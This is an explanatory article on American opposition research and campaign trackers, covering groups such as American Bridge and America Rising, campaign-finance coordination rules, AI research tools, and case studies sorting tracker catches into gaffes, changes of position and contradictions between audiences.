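# Opposition research and campaign trackers as auditors of candidates, and whether rivals could check AI systems the same way

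## What are opposition research and campaign trackers?

Opposition research means gathering information about a political opponent to use against them. American parties, campaigns and allied groups pay people to do it full time. Researchers go through a rival's votes, speeches, court cases, financial disclosures and old press coverage, and put what they find into a sourced file called a research book. Some research books run to hundreds of pages. When Paul Ryan was the Republican candidate for vice president in 2012, a Democratic group posted a 290-page book about him on its website.

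Campaigns also use trackers, because documents miss whatever a candidate says in a church hall with no reporter present. A tracker is a person paid to follow an opposing candidate and record their appearances. Most are in their twenties and near the start of a political career. The Los Angeles Times' 2006 article *Political 'Tracker' Is Looking for Err Time* profiled Kevin O'Brien, a 24-year-old whom the Montana Democrats paid $2,750 a month to film the Republican senator Conrad Burns. O'Brien had driven more than 16,000 miles in his own car and had about 50 hours of Burns on tape. Groups that track candidates on a large scale keep a tracking archive, a searchable store of recordings, transcripts and event reports.

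Many of the largest outside groups in American elections are super political action committees (super PACs). The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law, defines them in *Registering as a Super PAC* as committees that may take unlimited contributions to pay for independent political activity. But they may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate their communications with them.

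O'Brien's employers sent him out to help defeat Burns, not to give a balanced account of him. That makes a tracker an adversarial auditor, someone who gains when the party they examine is found to be at fault. An accountant who signs off a company's books, by contrast, is supposed to be an independent auditor with no stake in the result. An AI company that tested a competitor's model and published its faults would also be an adversarial auditor.

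### What a tracker can catch

Suppose that a tracker spends a summer following an imaginary Senate candidate named Hale.

Hale thanks workers at a factory gate but names the wrong town, then jokes that nobody could tell the two towns apart. This is a gaffe, a damaging remark that need not contradict anything else the speaker has said. One recording is enough to prove that Hale said it, but voters may learn nothing from it about what Hale would do in office.

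Hale voted for a fuel tax in 2019 and now promises every crowd to repeal it. This is a change of position, meaning that the candidate's view differs over time but not by audience. The evidence is the old vote and the new speech, and a researcher could often find both without leaving the office. The change also has an innocent explanation, since people change their minds and circumstances change.

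On Tuesday, Hale tells a ranchers' dinner that she will vote against a water bill. On Thursday, she tells a conservation group in the city that she will vote for it. This is an audience-dependent contradiction, which means saying incompatible things to different audiences in the same period. It is harder to explain away than a change of position over time, but also much harder to prove. Hale has no reason to say either thing in front of the other group, so proving the contradiction requires a usable record of both events. Paper research rarely provides that, which is the best argument for sending a person with a camera.

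News coverage and the groups that do this work tend to put these three together under words such as "flip-flop" and "gotcha". A tracker's employer has little reason to separate them, because any of them can be used in an advertisement. But they are very different kinds of evidence about whether rivals keep candidates honest.

### From the library to the camera

Opposition research dates back to at least 1858, when Abraham Lincoln's law partner, William Herndon, searched the Illinois State Library for material to use against Stephen Douglas. It became systematic in the 1970s, when Ken Khachigian, a speechwriter in the Nixon administration, suggested that Republicans keep permanent files on individual politicians instead of rushing to gather material before each race.

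Computers made those files much more useful. In 1984 the Republican National Committee set up an Opposition Research Group with its own budget of $1.1 million. Its staff entered voting records, speeches from the Congressional Record, press clippings, transcripts and campaign literature on eight Democratic presidential candidates into a database. They were looking for inconsistencies, which are easier to find when a computer can retrieve everything a person has said on a subject. The database grew into a network that drew on Republicans in all 50 states, and senior staff could consult it from Air Force One. Spending also grew, with Republicans reporting that they put $6 million into research on Bill Clinton in 1992.

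Filming opponents developed alongside this, with less notice. In the 1990s and earlier, campaigns sent people to follow their opponents with cameras or tape recorders. In 2002 Phil Press, one of the first modern trackers, filmed Ed Rendell, then running for governor of Pennsylvania, asleep at an African-American Chamber of Commerce event. The story made the front page of a newspaper. Rendell still won, and four years later his re-election campaign hired Press to train its own trackers.

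These early trackers lacked a cheap way to publish. Michael Cornfield, a campaign-technology specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that campaigns once had to persuade the news media to run such material or pay for an advertisement. After YouTube opened in 2005, they no longer had to do either. O'Brien's clip of Burns apparently nodding off at a farm-bill hearing drew more than 75,000 views.

Trackers became famous after an incident in Virginia in August 2006. A 20-year-old tracker of Indian descent was filming George Allen, a Republican senator seeking re-election, for Allen's Democratic opponent, Jim Webb. Allen noticed him, pointed him out to the crowd and called him "macaca". Critics took the word as a racial insult. Allen said he had made it up and meant no offence, and he apologised. The story dominated coverage of the race for days, and in November Allen lost by fewer than 10,000 votes.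 The video may well have decided such a close race, though many other factors could also have done so.

Allen's remark was a gaffe. The tracker had not uncovered a hidden position or caught him telling one audience something he denied to another, so the case that convinced both parties to pay for trackers is little evidence that trackers catch two-faced candidates. It did show that an hour of dull filming could be worth more than a large advertising budget.

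The money to do this on a national scale followed from two court rulings in 2010. In January the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections. On 26 March a federal appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, struck down the limit of $5,000 a year on what an individual could give a political committee, for groups that only spend independently. According to FEC (2010), the appeals court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, then gifts to such groups "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption" either.

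The judges left the reporting rules in place, so super PACs must still tell the FEC who gives to them and what they spend. But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that a donor may be an organisation whose own backers remain unnamed.

### American Bridge 21st Century

David Brock founded American Bridge 21st Century in November 2010, eight months after the *SpeechNow* ruling. Brock had made his name as a self-described "right-wing hit man" before he changed sides and set up Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media. Wealthy Democratic donors and labour unions supply most of American Bridge's money. FactCheck.org's *American Bridge 21st Century* lists the financier George Soros as the group's largest donor of 2016, with $2 million.

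The group reports to the FEC as AB PAC. The table combines yearly totals from Ballotpedia's *American Bridge 21st Century* with figures for the first seven months of 2026 from AB PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

| Period | Receipts ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 2016 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 2018 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 2020 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| 2022 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
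| 2024 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
| January–July 2026 | 24.3 | 20.3 |

American Bridge has become a large advertiser since the 2016 elections, so the jump after 2018 is not evidence of a boom in tracking. For those elections the group raised and spent nearly $20 million. According to FactCheck.org, only $143,000 of that paid for independent expenditures, the advertising that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate. Most of the rest went on salaries, including those of researchers, and on fundraising consultants. In June 2026 the group announced a $50 million advertising campaign for the midterms, aimed at more than a dozen House and Senate races, according to *Democratic group launches ad campaign to help flip control of Congress* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By the end of July AB PAC had reported $5.0 million in independent expenditures for the year, $4.0 million of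 it in July. It listed another $13.2 million under a catch-all category for other disbursements, so the summary figures do not show how much the group spends on research.

The FEC's *Top 50 Committees with Non-Contribution Accounts (Hybrid PACs) by Cash on Hand* (2025) lists American Bridge as a hybrid PAC, though nearly everyone calls it a super PAC. Hybrid PACs keep a second account, subject to contribution limits, from which they may give to candidates. In practice, the difference is tiny for American Bridge. Contributions under the limits made up less than $12,000 of the $24.3 million it took in between January and July 2026, and it gave nothing to federal candidates in those months.

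Published counts of American Bridge 21st Century's field staff are a few years old, with more than 50 trackers in 2013 and more than 40 in 2018, but the group was hiring for 2026. Its *Tracker/Field Researcher (GA)* (2026) offered $60,000 a year, overtime and a union contract to someone near Atlanta with a reliable car and free evenings. Its Alaska, Ohio and Iowa advertisements listed the same duties. The group's *Media Monitor* offered a starting salary of $65,000 for work on broadcast and online material, and its *Research Director for House Campaigns* required at least three election cycles of experience in the trade.

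Much of this research and footage used to go only to allies. American Bridge still offers Democratic partners its archive of about 15 years of footage, but in January 2026 it also opened its research books on 37 Republican candidates to the public, with AI search tools (American Bridge 21st Century, 2026).

### America Rising

After the 2012 elections, Republicans were convinced that they had fallen behind in opposition research. A former aide at the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, recalled in the Washington Examiner's *America Rising comes into the spotlight* (2014) that American Bridge's research department had been three times the size of the committee's. The Republican National Committee also identified research as a weakness in its review of the defeat.

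In the same week as that review, three operatives responded by announcing an opposition research firm, America Rising. Roll Call's *Republicans Launch Opposition Research Firm* names them as Joe Pounder, Tim Miller and Matt Rhoades, who had managed Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. All three had worked at the Republican National Committee, two of them as its research director. Rhoades filed America Rising's papers with the FEC on 21 March 2013, though some accounts date it to 2012.

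The founders split America Rising into a company and a super PAC. The company, America Rising LLC, sold research and tracking to campaigns, party committees and conservative groups. The super PAC, America Rising PAC, handled publicity and digital advertising. The split was legally useful because a super PAC may not coordinate its spending with a candidate, while a company may sell to anyone. In Alaska's 2014 Senate race, the Republican candidate, Dan Sullivan, and an outside group supporting him used identical America Rising files. Miller defended this by saying that clients bought the same information and decided separately what to do with it.

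The Washington Examiner reported that by April 2014 America Rising had more than 50 full-time staff in 17 states and about a dozen part-time trackers. The paper still expected American Bridge to field roughly twice as many people that year. Pounder and Miller put their budget for 2013 and 2014 at $10 million to $15 million. Outsiders cannot check that figure, because a private company does not have to publish its accounts.

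The super PAC shrank, taking in less than $600,000 in 2022, and filed a termination report on 21 July 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *America Rising*. The company stayed in business, and in 2025 Matt Wall, who had been deputy executive director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee for the 2024 elections, bought it and became its president. As a result, anyone can look up AB PAC's income month by month, but its Republican counterpart files nothing comparable.

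### The parties' own staff

Parties and candidates still do this work alongside outside groups. Both national parties employ research directors and keep databases on opponents. State parties hire trackers, as Montana's did, and candidates in large races often have their own. In New Jersey's 2021 election for governor, the Democratic incumbent's campaign sent a tracker to so many Republican town halls that the Republican candidate began introducing him by name.

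People move easily between these employers. Zach Parkinson directed research at the Republican National Committee, left to help found a private research firm called Argus Insight in April 2023, and returned to the committee as communications director in February 2025 (Hiar, 2025, *Top execs leave oppo firm that targeted climate litigants*). Argus claimed to have 22 full-time investigators and media analysts. Some of its research concerned people suing the oil industry, so there is also a market for these skills outside elections.

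### What the groups promise

On its page for job seekers and volunteers, American Bridge 21st Century promises to help people see "when Republican candidates are pretending to be something they're not". It says officials should have "one set of principles, not one for each set of special ...", which is close to a definition of the audience-dependent contradiction. In America Rising's founding statement, Rhoades spoke of "holding Democrats accountable for their actions and records". The super PAC did this largely by comparing Democrats' speeches and media appearances with their earlier public statements.

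Both groups also say openly that they want to help their own side win. American Bridge speaks of "helping deliver Democratic victories", and America Rising LLC offers conservatives the information "necessary to execute winning campaigns". Neither promises to tell the public when an opponent has been consistent.

Rodell Mollineau, then president of American Bridge and now its treasurer, told Roll Call in 2013 that some of the group's best research came from "hypocrisy" in Republican primaries. Candidates took extreme positions to please the Tea Party, a conservative movement, and then moved back for the general election. His example fits two of the categories, because the audience had changed and months had also passed. A candidate in that position can always claim an honest change of mind, and footage of the two speeches would not show whether the claim was true.

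## How does a tracking operation turn footage into a published contradiction?

A contradiction usually starts as two unremarkable recordings that nobody has compared. Publishing it as a clip takes a tracker, an archive, a researcher and someone who knows which reporters to call, and most of the work happens before anyone can tell whether there is a story.

### Finding the event and getting in

The tracker first has to find out where the candidate will be. Arizona Agenda, a political newsletter, reported that candidates in the state's 2022 campaign had mostly stopped listing speaking events on their websites, so trackers needed enough local knowledge to work out which club or party meeting a candidate would attend.

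American Bridge collects the results in TrackerBase, a calendar of every event the group has tracked or plans to track. American Bridge 21st Century's *Become An American Bridge Partner* describes two ways for allied groups to use it. Subscribers receive reports on a particular candidate by email, and users can log in to search past and future reports on their own targets.

Candidates usually tolerate trackers at public events. Trackers also try to slip past campaign staff into private events, but by custom they leave when asked. In March 2022, two trackers went to a Democratic meeting in Yavapai County, Arizona, where the hosts did not allow outside cameras. They asked the events chair to throw them out on camera so they would have something to tell their bosses, and he did. Online events are easier to enter. When a group of Arizona Democrats moved their meetings to Zoom in 2020, their opponents'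 trackers joined and asked leading questions. The Democrats identified them because the trackers had registered with their own phone numbers and addresses.

Some trackers still question candidates or follow them closely, but American Bridge now prefers its trackers to go unnoticed. In Shirazi's *Bonus Interview*, a 2025 podcast, the group's president, Pat Dennis, recalled tracking Chris Christie in New Jersey in 2009. His employers told him to "get that camera in his face and make them nervous". They could do little else with a tracker then, because video was rare on social media and publishing a clip meant sending a tape to local news stations. Now that the group can review and distribute almost everything a candidate says, Dennis argued, an unnoticed tracker is more useful because he or she gets into more events and the candidate is more likely to relax.

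American Bridge 21st Century's *Tracker / Field Researcher (MN)*, an advertisement for a post in Minneapolis during the 2026 elections, lists finding events, editing footage, picking out key moments and patterns, and writing reports, as well as filming. Camera experience is "preferred but not required". The salary is $60,000, the same as for the post near Atlanta. In 2022, according to Arizona Agenda, the group offered about $47,000 for a similar job in Arizona, which included organising volunteers to press candidates with questions. The Arizona Democratic Party was offering a "research tracker" about $5,000 a month that year.

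### From the recording to the archive

A tracker who has heard the same speech 50 times will notice when a line changes. Michael Brodkorb, who tracked the Democratic senator Paul Wellstone for a Republican opponent in 1996, told MinnPost in 2018 that he had come to know Wellstone's speeches by heart. When he later ran research for Minnesota's Republicans, he wanted video from both Minneapolis and smaller Mankato, because candidates tended to take slightly different positions in each.

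Trackers can send urgent material to headquarters almost at once. National Review reported that by January 2016 they could stream an event live to colleagues, who could have a gaffe online within the hour. Routine material moves more slowly. *Tracking Politicians*, a 2013 International Business Times article on how American Bridge works, describes trackers filing a detailed written report each day along with their footage. The report helps researchers in Washington decide what they can use immediately.

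The footage trackers film in the field and the broadcasts media monitoring staff capture then go into the Vault, American Bridge's tracking archive. Each item includes information about the candidate, a summary of the event, the date and an automated transcript. Partners can search the collection. In 2013 the group was still rebuilding its database to allow keyword searches.

An event summary may be more valuable than a full transcript for catching contradictions between what a candidate tells different audiences. A transcript of Hale's Tuesday speech would contain her promise on the water bill but might not mention that her listeners were ranchers. Digital Democracy, which transcribes state legislative hearings, ran into a similar problem. According to its slides (Digital Democracy, 2025), a basic transcript "makes no sense without context", and somebody has to add who is speaking, whom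 they represent and which side they are on.

Trackers can spend months filming footage that nobody ever uses. Tracking groups keep it anyway because a remark can become useful later. During the 2012 Republican primaries, an American Bridge tracker filmed Mitt Romney saying that illegal immigrants came to the United States for a "free deal". The clip attracted little attention at the time, but Democratic groups later used it in Spanish-language advertisements, which let them aim it at the voters most likely to object.

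### What researchers at headquarters can see

In January 2012 Romney told an audience that he earned speakers' fees "from time to time, but not very much". An American Bridge tracker and several news organisations recorded the remark. But American Bridge's researchers had already compiled a large research book on Romney and knew the fees came to $374,327.62 in 12 months. Within hours the group was circulating a video that added up the fees to the sound of a cash register. More than 100 local NBC stations played part of it the next morning.

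Journalists had recorded the same words, so American Bridge's advantage came from its research book. A tracker in the room can see who is listening, how they react and whether the candidate has departed from the usual speech. A researcher can then compare the new remark with old votes, financial disclosures, interviews and reports from trackers in other towns. Romney's remark conflicted with a financial record, so the researchers didn't need a second speech. When the conflict is between two speeches to different audiences, headquarters may be the only place that has both recordings.

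The main argument for putting tracking, research and communications in one organization is that "each part makes the other part more valuable", as Rodell Mollineau of American Bridge told the International Business Times. He said nobody had combined all three in that way before. Tim Miller of America Rising described the older Republican arrangement as "research guys in the basement" who wrote a huge book and passed it to the communications team, which passed it to the advertising team. In 2013 he complained to the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that courthouse documents went across the country to communications directors with no experience of reading them, and that things "get lost in translation". America Rising planned to seat its researchers with its press and digital staff, and to keep its research online so that clients could see a section change as news broke.

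Mollineau and Miller were both promoting their own organisations, but the Romney video still supports their claims, because a separate press team would have had to know the figure existed before asking for it.

A permanent shared operation also saves allied groups money and preserves research between elections. Groups such as the League of Conservation Voters, whose political arm spent $15 million on the 2012 elections, could use American Bridge's material at no cost and put their own money into advertising. Dennis told Shirazi that he had spent years building research departments for individual campaigns, only for everyone to leave after election day. The next department may then have to rediscover what a candidate said four years ago.

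### Choosing where to publish

Staff can offer a finding to a reporter, post it themselves or save it for an advertisement. Going to a reporter is slower and gives up control of the story, but a good news outlet will check the material independently, which may make it easier for voters to believe. Dennis said he would rather see damaging news about a House Republican on a local television station than in the New York Times, because swing voters get more of their information from local television. He also defended newspapers as an outlet for investigations, arguing that people on TikTok seldom do original research, so what they discuss often began in a traditional paper.

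Posting directly is faster, and it makes most sense when nobody can dispute what the candidate said. In August 2012 an American Bridge tracker was watching a local television interview with Todd Akin, the Republican Senate candidate in Missouri, when Akin claimed that women's bodies could prevent pregnancy after "legitimate rape". The tracker alerted staff in Washington, who immediately put the clip on YouTube and then sent it to a handful of reporters, who could compare it with the broadcast.

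When no reporters attend an event, a recording of it is harder for outsiders to verify but may also be more valuable. Dennis said American Bridge had several such recordings from Virginia's 2025 governor's race. The group also released audio of the Republican candidate, Winsome Earle-Sears, saying that losing a job was not unusual. She was talking about federal job cuts, and Virginia has a huge number of federal employees.

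### What a super PAC may share

The campaign that would gain most from a clip often cannot simply ask for it. The FEC's *Making in-kind contributions to candidates* explains that donated goods and services count as contributions, valued at their normal price or the going commercial rate, as does the amount of any discount. A super PAC may not contribute to federal candidates, so it cannot donate a private research book to a campaign. American Bridge, a hybrid PAC, could do so only through its limited account and within the contribution limits.

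America Rising avoids this problem by charging campaigns market rates for research, because a campaign that pays the usual price has not received a gift. Miller's company had to charge these rates even to candidates it badly wanted to help.

American Bridge publishes its material so that campaigns can use it. In 2012, Democratic campaigns still paid their own trackers, because they could not put American Bridge's footage in an advertisement unless the group had already posted it somewhere public, such as YouTube. Before the 2020 election, the group put 1,043 pages of research on Donald Trump online. Politico's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026) gives avoiding illegal coordination as one reason for sharing material publicly like this. America Rising's Minnesota consultant told MinnPost in 2018 that the group worked with reporters to get information out, and "once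 it is public, it can be used in ads".

The coordination rules decide when an outside group's advertisement becomes a contribution to the candidate it helps. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a test with three parts, and an advertisement must meet all of them:

- Someone other than the campaign pays for at least some of it.
- It has a certain kind of content, such as a call to elect or defeat a named candidate.
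- The payer and the campaign have dealt with each other in a way that the rules cover, such as a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans.

Information from a public source, such as a speech, a newspaper article or any publicly available website, is largely exempt from the third part. But according to the FEC's *Coordinated communications final rules* (2006), the payer must be able to show that the source was public, and the exemption does not cover an advertisement that a candidate requested or suggested. A super PAC may therefore use facts from a campaign's website in an independent advertisement. However, paying to republish footage or other material that the campaign produced generally counts as a contribution by the payer, even without coordination, and a super PAC may not make such a contribution.

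A firm that sells the same research to a campaign and an outside group, as America Rising did in Alaska in 2014, also risks making the group's advertisements count as coordinated with the candidate. Under the current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, this can happen if the firm helps to produce an advertisement within 120 days of doing certain kinds of work for the candidate, and passes on information from that work that matters to the advertisement and did not come from a public source. Firms can protect themselves with a firewall, a written policy that stops information flowing between the staff who serve the two clients.

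A group that posts material on its own website relies on another rule, which the FEC adopted in 2006 and which exempts unpaid internet communications. A campaign need not report such a post as a contribution, even if the group wrote it in coordination with the campaign. Correct the Record, a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016, tried to stretch this rule to cover the polls, teams of fact-checkers and lengthy research memos it paid for while openly coordinating with her campaign. It argued that these were all "inputs" to unpaid posts. A watchdog group, the Campaign Legal Center, complained that close to $6 million of this spending amounted to undisclosed contributions, and the FEC dismissed the complaint.

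In July 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. Pillard (2024), in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission*, wrote for the court that the exemption could not cover spending "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. The ruling did not settle exactly which spending the exemption covers. The commission then dismissed the complaint a second time, according to a later note in FEC (2024). A district court accepted in January 2025 that the commission had followed the instructions it was given, and the Campaign Legal Center appealed again in February. A group that posts a finished clip on its own website faces much less legal risk than one that pays researchers to find whatever a campaign asks for.

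These restrictions apply to dealings with federal candidates and parties. American Bridge can share freely with other super PACs, and states set their own rules for state elections. Dennis said Virginia's law allowed the group to work directly with campaigns there in 2025, something it was "not used to".

### What AI has changed

AI has made it much easier to find what a politician said on the record. In March 2025 the GDELT Project (2025), which analyses news coverage from around the world, announced that it had finished machine transcription of every uncaptioned broadcast since 2001 in the TV News Archive. It then kept transcribing new ones. That November, Quorum (2025), which sells software to lobbyists and government-affairs teams, introduced searchable transcripts of state committee hearings. Within hours of a hearing, clients can search for a keyword, speaker or bill number and go straight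 to that point in the video.

Other companies want to automate the research book itself. Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research* profiles Civly, whose founder, Dan Barkhuff, had earlier started an anti-Trump super PAC. Civly's software gathers property and criminal records, campaign-finance data and social media posts. Barkhuff says it does in minutes what takes people days, and gives a source for everything it finds. If an opponent posts on X, it can script an attack ad within minutes. Users can let it draw on blogs and Wikipedia or limit it to publications such as the New York Times. Local and state candidates have signed up, but Barkhuff is selling the product, and these speeds don't show how often the software gets things wrong.

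The most visible change at American Bridge has been in distribution. Dennis told Politico that Democrats had enough opposition research in recent elections but struggled to get it to voters who learn about politics from podcasts and group chats. The public research books that the group opened in January 2026 come with a Research Agent, an AI tool that searches several of the group's databases and writes a summary with links to the original articles, videos and public records. Users can also connect the material to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its announcement, the group warned that chatbots on their own "hallucinate, misunderstand context" and are not built for opposition research. It said it had fixed this by giving them direct access to its files.

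Restricting an AI model to a fixed set of documents and linking to them is only a partial fix. It reduces guessing and lets readers check quotations, but the model can still misread a document, and American Bridge compiled these documents to help defeat the people in them. Politico notes that the Research Agent does not search the wider internet. If a candidate explained a vote in an interview that the researchers left out, a user could follow every link without learning about the explanation.

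In Campaigns & Elections' *From the War Room to AI* (2025), Joe Pounder, one of America Rising's founders, expected AI to take over routine tasks and leave researchers more time for "connecting the dots". He thought researchers had a growing duty to verify what they found because anyone could now publish anything. He also thought AI was still worse than an experienced researcher at detecting tone, intention and context. AI may have narrowed that gap since then, but it cannot search a speech that nobody recorded, so the more private the event, the more the operation depends on someone there recording it on a phone.

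### One contradiction, from two recordings to a clip

The imaginary candidate Hale promises ranchers on Tuesday to oppose the water bill, then promises conservationists on Thursday to support it. A careful team might handle the two promises as follows, though a hurried one could skip several of the checks.

On Tuesday evening a tracker films Hale's whole speech at the ranchers' dinner. Her report gives the place, the host and the time, and notes that Hale came out against the water bill 23 minutes in. That night she uploads the uncut file and checks that it plays from start to finish.

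The conservation group streams Thursday's event on its website, and a media monitor saves a copy. The monitor checks the event listing to confirm that Hale spoke that day. If the stream had been a replay of a speech from last year, the two recordings would show a change of position, which is a weaker charge.

Software transcribes both speeches but renders Hale's "I can't vote for it" on Tuesday as "I can vote for it". Anyone searching the archive would conclude that she had told both audiences the same thing. A researcher notices that the transcript doesn't match the tracker's report, listens to the recording and corrects it. She then listens to Thursday's speech as well, since the software could have made the opposite mistake there.

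Next the researcher checks that Hale was talking about the same bill both times. Hale called it "the water bill" on Tuesday and "the river bill" on Thursday. The legislative record contains only one bill that fits both descriptions, and nobody amended it between the two speeches. The researcher also looks through the research book and Hale's press releases for any announcement on Wednesday that Hale had changed her mind, and finds none.

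A press officer cuts the clip and plays several minutes before and after each quotation. On Thursday Hale added that she would like ranchers to receive compensation, but that she would vote for the bill either way. The press officer keeps that sentence in. Without it, Hale's staff could accuse the group of hiding a condition, and people would argue about the editing instead. A colleague who did not work on the clip compares it with the full recordings, and the group's lawyer confirms that nobody from the rival campaign asked for it.

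The press officer offers the story to a local television reporter, along with both uncut recordings and the history of the bill. The reporter checks them and asks Hale for a comment. After the station runs its story, the group posts the clip on its public website, with the date and place of each speech on screen and links to the full recordings. Hale's opponent can now download the clip like anyone else.

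## What do trackers catch, and how much of it is different messages for different audiences?

Few documented catches resemble the Hale clip, which pairs a promise to one audience with the opposite promise to another. Most of the famous ones are gaffes, and often someone other than a tracker recorded them. The table sorts eight cases since the Allen incident of 2006. All eight attracted press attention, so they are not a representative sample of what trackers catch.

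| Candidate | What came out | Type | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Klobuchar, 2006 | She mixed up two former officials | Gaffe | Republican tracker |
| Jon Bruning, 2011 | He compared welfare recipients to raccoons | Gaffe | American Bridge tracker |
| Todd Akin, 2012 | He made a false claim about rape and pregnancy | Gaffe | Television station |
| Bruce Braley, 2014 | He belittled a popular senator | Gaffe | Someone other than a tracker |
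| Tedra Cobb, 2018 | She backed a gun ban that she kept out of her campaign | Audience-dependent, though one side was silence | 17-year-old whom Republicans paid |
| Abdul El-Sayed, 2026 | He had made awkward comments on old podcasts | Change of position, by his campaign's account | The podcasts themselves |
| Dan Osborn, 2026 | He called a border wall he had praised a symbol of racism | Audience-dependent | Unknown |
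| Mike Rogers, 2026 | He proposed police at polling places | Gaffe | Unknown |

### Gaffes

In August 2011 Jon Bruning, Nebraska's attorney general and the favourite to win a Senate seat the following year, spoke at a conservative festival. He complained about biologists who had lured endangered beetles into buckets to move them away from a building site. Raccoons had found the buckets and eaten the beetles. He said raccoons take the easy way if people let them, "just like welfare recipients all across America".

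A tracker from American Bridge, which was then a few months old, filmed the speech. According to International Business Times, the clip caused trouble for Bruning's campaign for weeks. He lost the Republican primary in May 2012, though several other things had also gone wrong for him. The winner, Deb Fischer, went on to win the seat for the Republicans, which American Bridge's president regretted.

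The clip showed voters something about Bruning's attitude to poor people, but it did not show him contradicting himself. He wanted welfare recipients to work, and there is no sign that he told other audiences anything else.

Todd Akin's remark about "legitimate rape" a year later was more informative, because it revealed a false belief that bore directly on abortion law. Minutes after the first news story appeared, the conservative editor John Podhoretz wrote that Republican hopes of controlling the Senate were gone. Akin's opponent, Claire McCaskill, had looked vulnerable but kept her seat. International Business Times credited American Bridge with her win. That seems too generous, since Akin had spoken on television and any viewer could have noticed the remark, though the group's tracker did notice it immediately and knew whom to tell.

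At a Texas fundraiser, Bruce Braley, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Iowa in 2014, dismissed Chuck Grassley, Iowa's senior senator, to an audience of lawyers as a farmer who had never been to law school. National Review reported that America Rising found the video and spread it widely, and that the remark kept coming up until Braley lost. No tracker had shot the footage. Braley plainly chose the line for lawyers and would hardly have used it with Iowa farmers, but he had not contradicted himself unless he had praised Grassley's legal judgment elsewhere.

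In both cases the research group was useful mainly for finding and distributing a recording. The same was true when Allen West, a Republican congressman from Florida, told a town hall in 2012 that about 80 Democrats in Congress were Communists. Local news sites reported his words, but WUSF's *When Politicians Slip, Video Trackers Are There* credits the video with carrying the story to national outlets.

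The journalist Michael Kinsley defined a gaffe as a politician accidentally telling the truth. Akin and Braley fit that definition, since both seem to have meant what they said, but many smaller catches don't. In 2006 a Republican tracker, Ryan Flynn, followed Amy Klobuchar through her first Senate campaign in Minnesota. He told MPR News' *Candidates have few secrets from campaign 'trackers'* that his biggest catch was Klobuchar confusing the former head of homeland security with the former head of the federal disaster agency. He had the clip on YouTube within hours, though voters probably learned little from it.

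Parties still publish this sort of material when they can get it. On 17 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, the Michigan Democratic Party posted audio of Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate, describing a plan to station police at polling places in a heavily Democratic city, according to Raw Story's *Leaked audio exposes MAGA Senate candidate's plan to station cops at polls* (2026). If the audio is a fair record, voters learned from it about a plan they had good reason to care about. It would be evidence that Rogers gave different audiences different messages only if he had told other people that he had no such plan.

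### Old statements

Exposing a candidate's change of position rarely depends on trackers. The Washington Examiner collected examples from the 2026 campaigns. A week before Wisconsin's August primary, a deleted 2020 post resurfaced in which Francesca Hong, a Democratic candidate for governor, had written that the United States "should cancel Thanksgiving". In Michigan, opponents of the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed circulated remarks from podcasts he had recorded years before. His campaign replied that "cherry-picked comments from old podcasts don't reflect his beliefs today".

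That reply may be true. To refute it, a researcher would need a recent recording of El-Sayed repeating the old view to friendlier listeners, since more old podcasts couldn't do so.

Trackers aren't the only source of new footage for these comparisons. American Bridge (2026) regularly publishes videos in a format it calls "shot/chaser", which places one clip after another. One from March 2026 begins at a Senate confirmation hearing, where Markwayne Mullin refused to rule out sending federal agents to polling places. The next clip shows him calling for "security" at elections. The hearing was public, so the group needed only an archive and somebody watching. The group uses the second clip to suggest what Mullin meant by his refusal, though the two clips don't contradict each other.

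### Two candidates who explained themselves

A remark by Tedra Cobb, a Democrat who ran for Congress in rural northern New York in 2018, comes closest to what tracking groups say they are looking for. That May, she told teenage supporters at a private home that she supported a ban on assault weapons but could not say so in public. According to KUER's *Local Candidates Are The Subject Of Political Tracking, Too*, she said she had been advised to keep quiet about it "because you will not win".

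A 17-year-old in the audience filmed Cobb's event. He had used a false name and claimed his phone was dead, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik* (2018). The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which runs the party's House campaigns, paid him nearly $1,000 in all. WSKG (2018) dates the first payment, of $651.53, to 31 May, less than two weeks after he made the recording, so it isn't clear whether he was already working for the committee when he filmed. The NRCC's spokesman told Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *National Republican Congressional Committee paid teen nearly $1,000 for Cobb video* (2018) that he was a tracker, whose job was to find out whether candidates were contradicting their stated positions. The spokesman also argued that the event was public because Cobb had advertised it on Facebook.

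The video appeared on an anonymous YouTube channel in July, and the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published a story about it the next day. Cobb responded that a ban was "a moot point", since Congress would not pass one and the president would not sign it. She also denied supporting a ban, despite what she had said in the video. By early August Elise Stefanik, the Republican who beat Cobb in November, had built an advertisement around the clip.

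She ran against Stefanik again in 2020 and lost again. In a debate less than two weeks before the election, she said she wanted "meaningful legislation banning", stopped, and later insisted that she did not support a gun ban, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Slip of the Gun*.

Before the video came out, a researcher could have searched Cobb's public statements without finding a direct contradiction. The Washington Free Beacon's *Dem Campaign Manager Leaves Race in Wake of Free Beacon Exposé* noted that her website listed the gun-control measures she favoured but left out a ban, so she had tailored her message by omission. The recording was such strong evidence because Cobb told the teenagers that she was keeping quiet in order to win, whereas an ordinary pair of clips leaves viewers to guess why a candidate said different things.

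Republicans found similar material on another Democrat. The NRCC's *Footage of radical Rebecca Cooke reveals she wants to ban assault weapons* (2024) publicised a recording of a congressional candidate in western Wisconsin who presented herself as a moderate.

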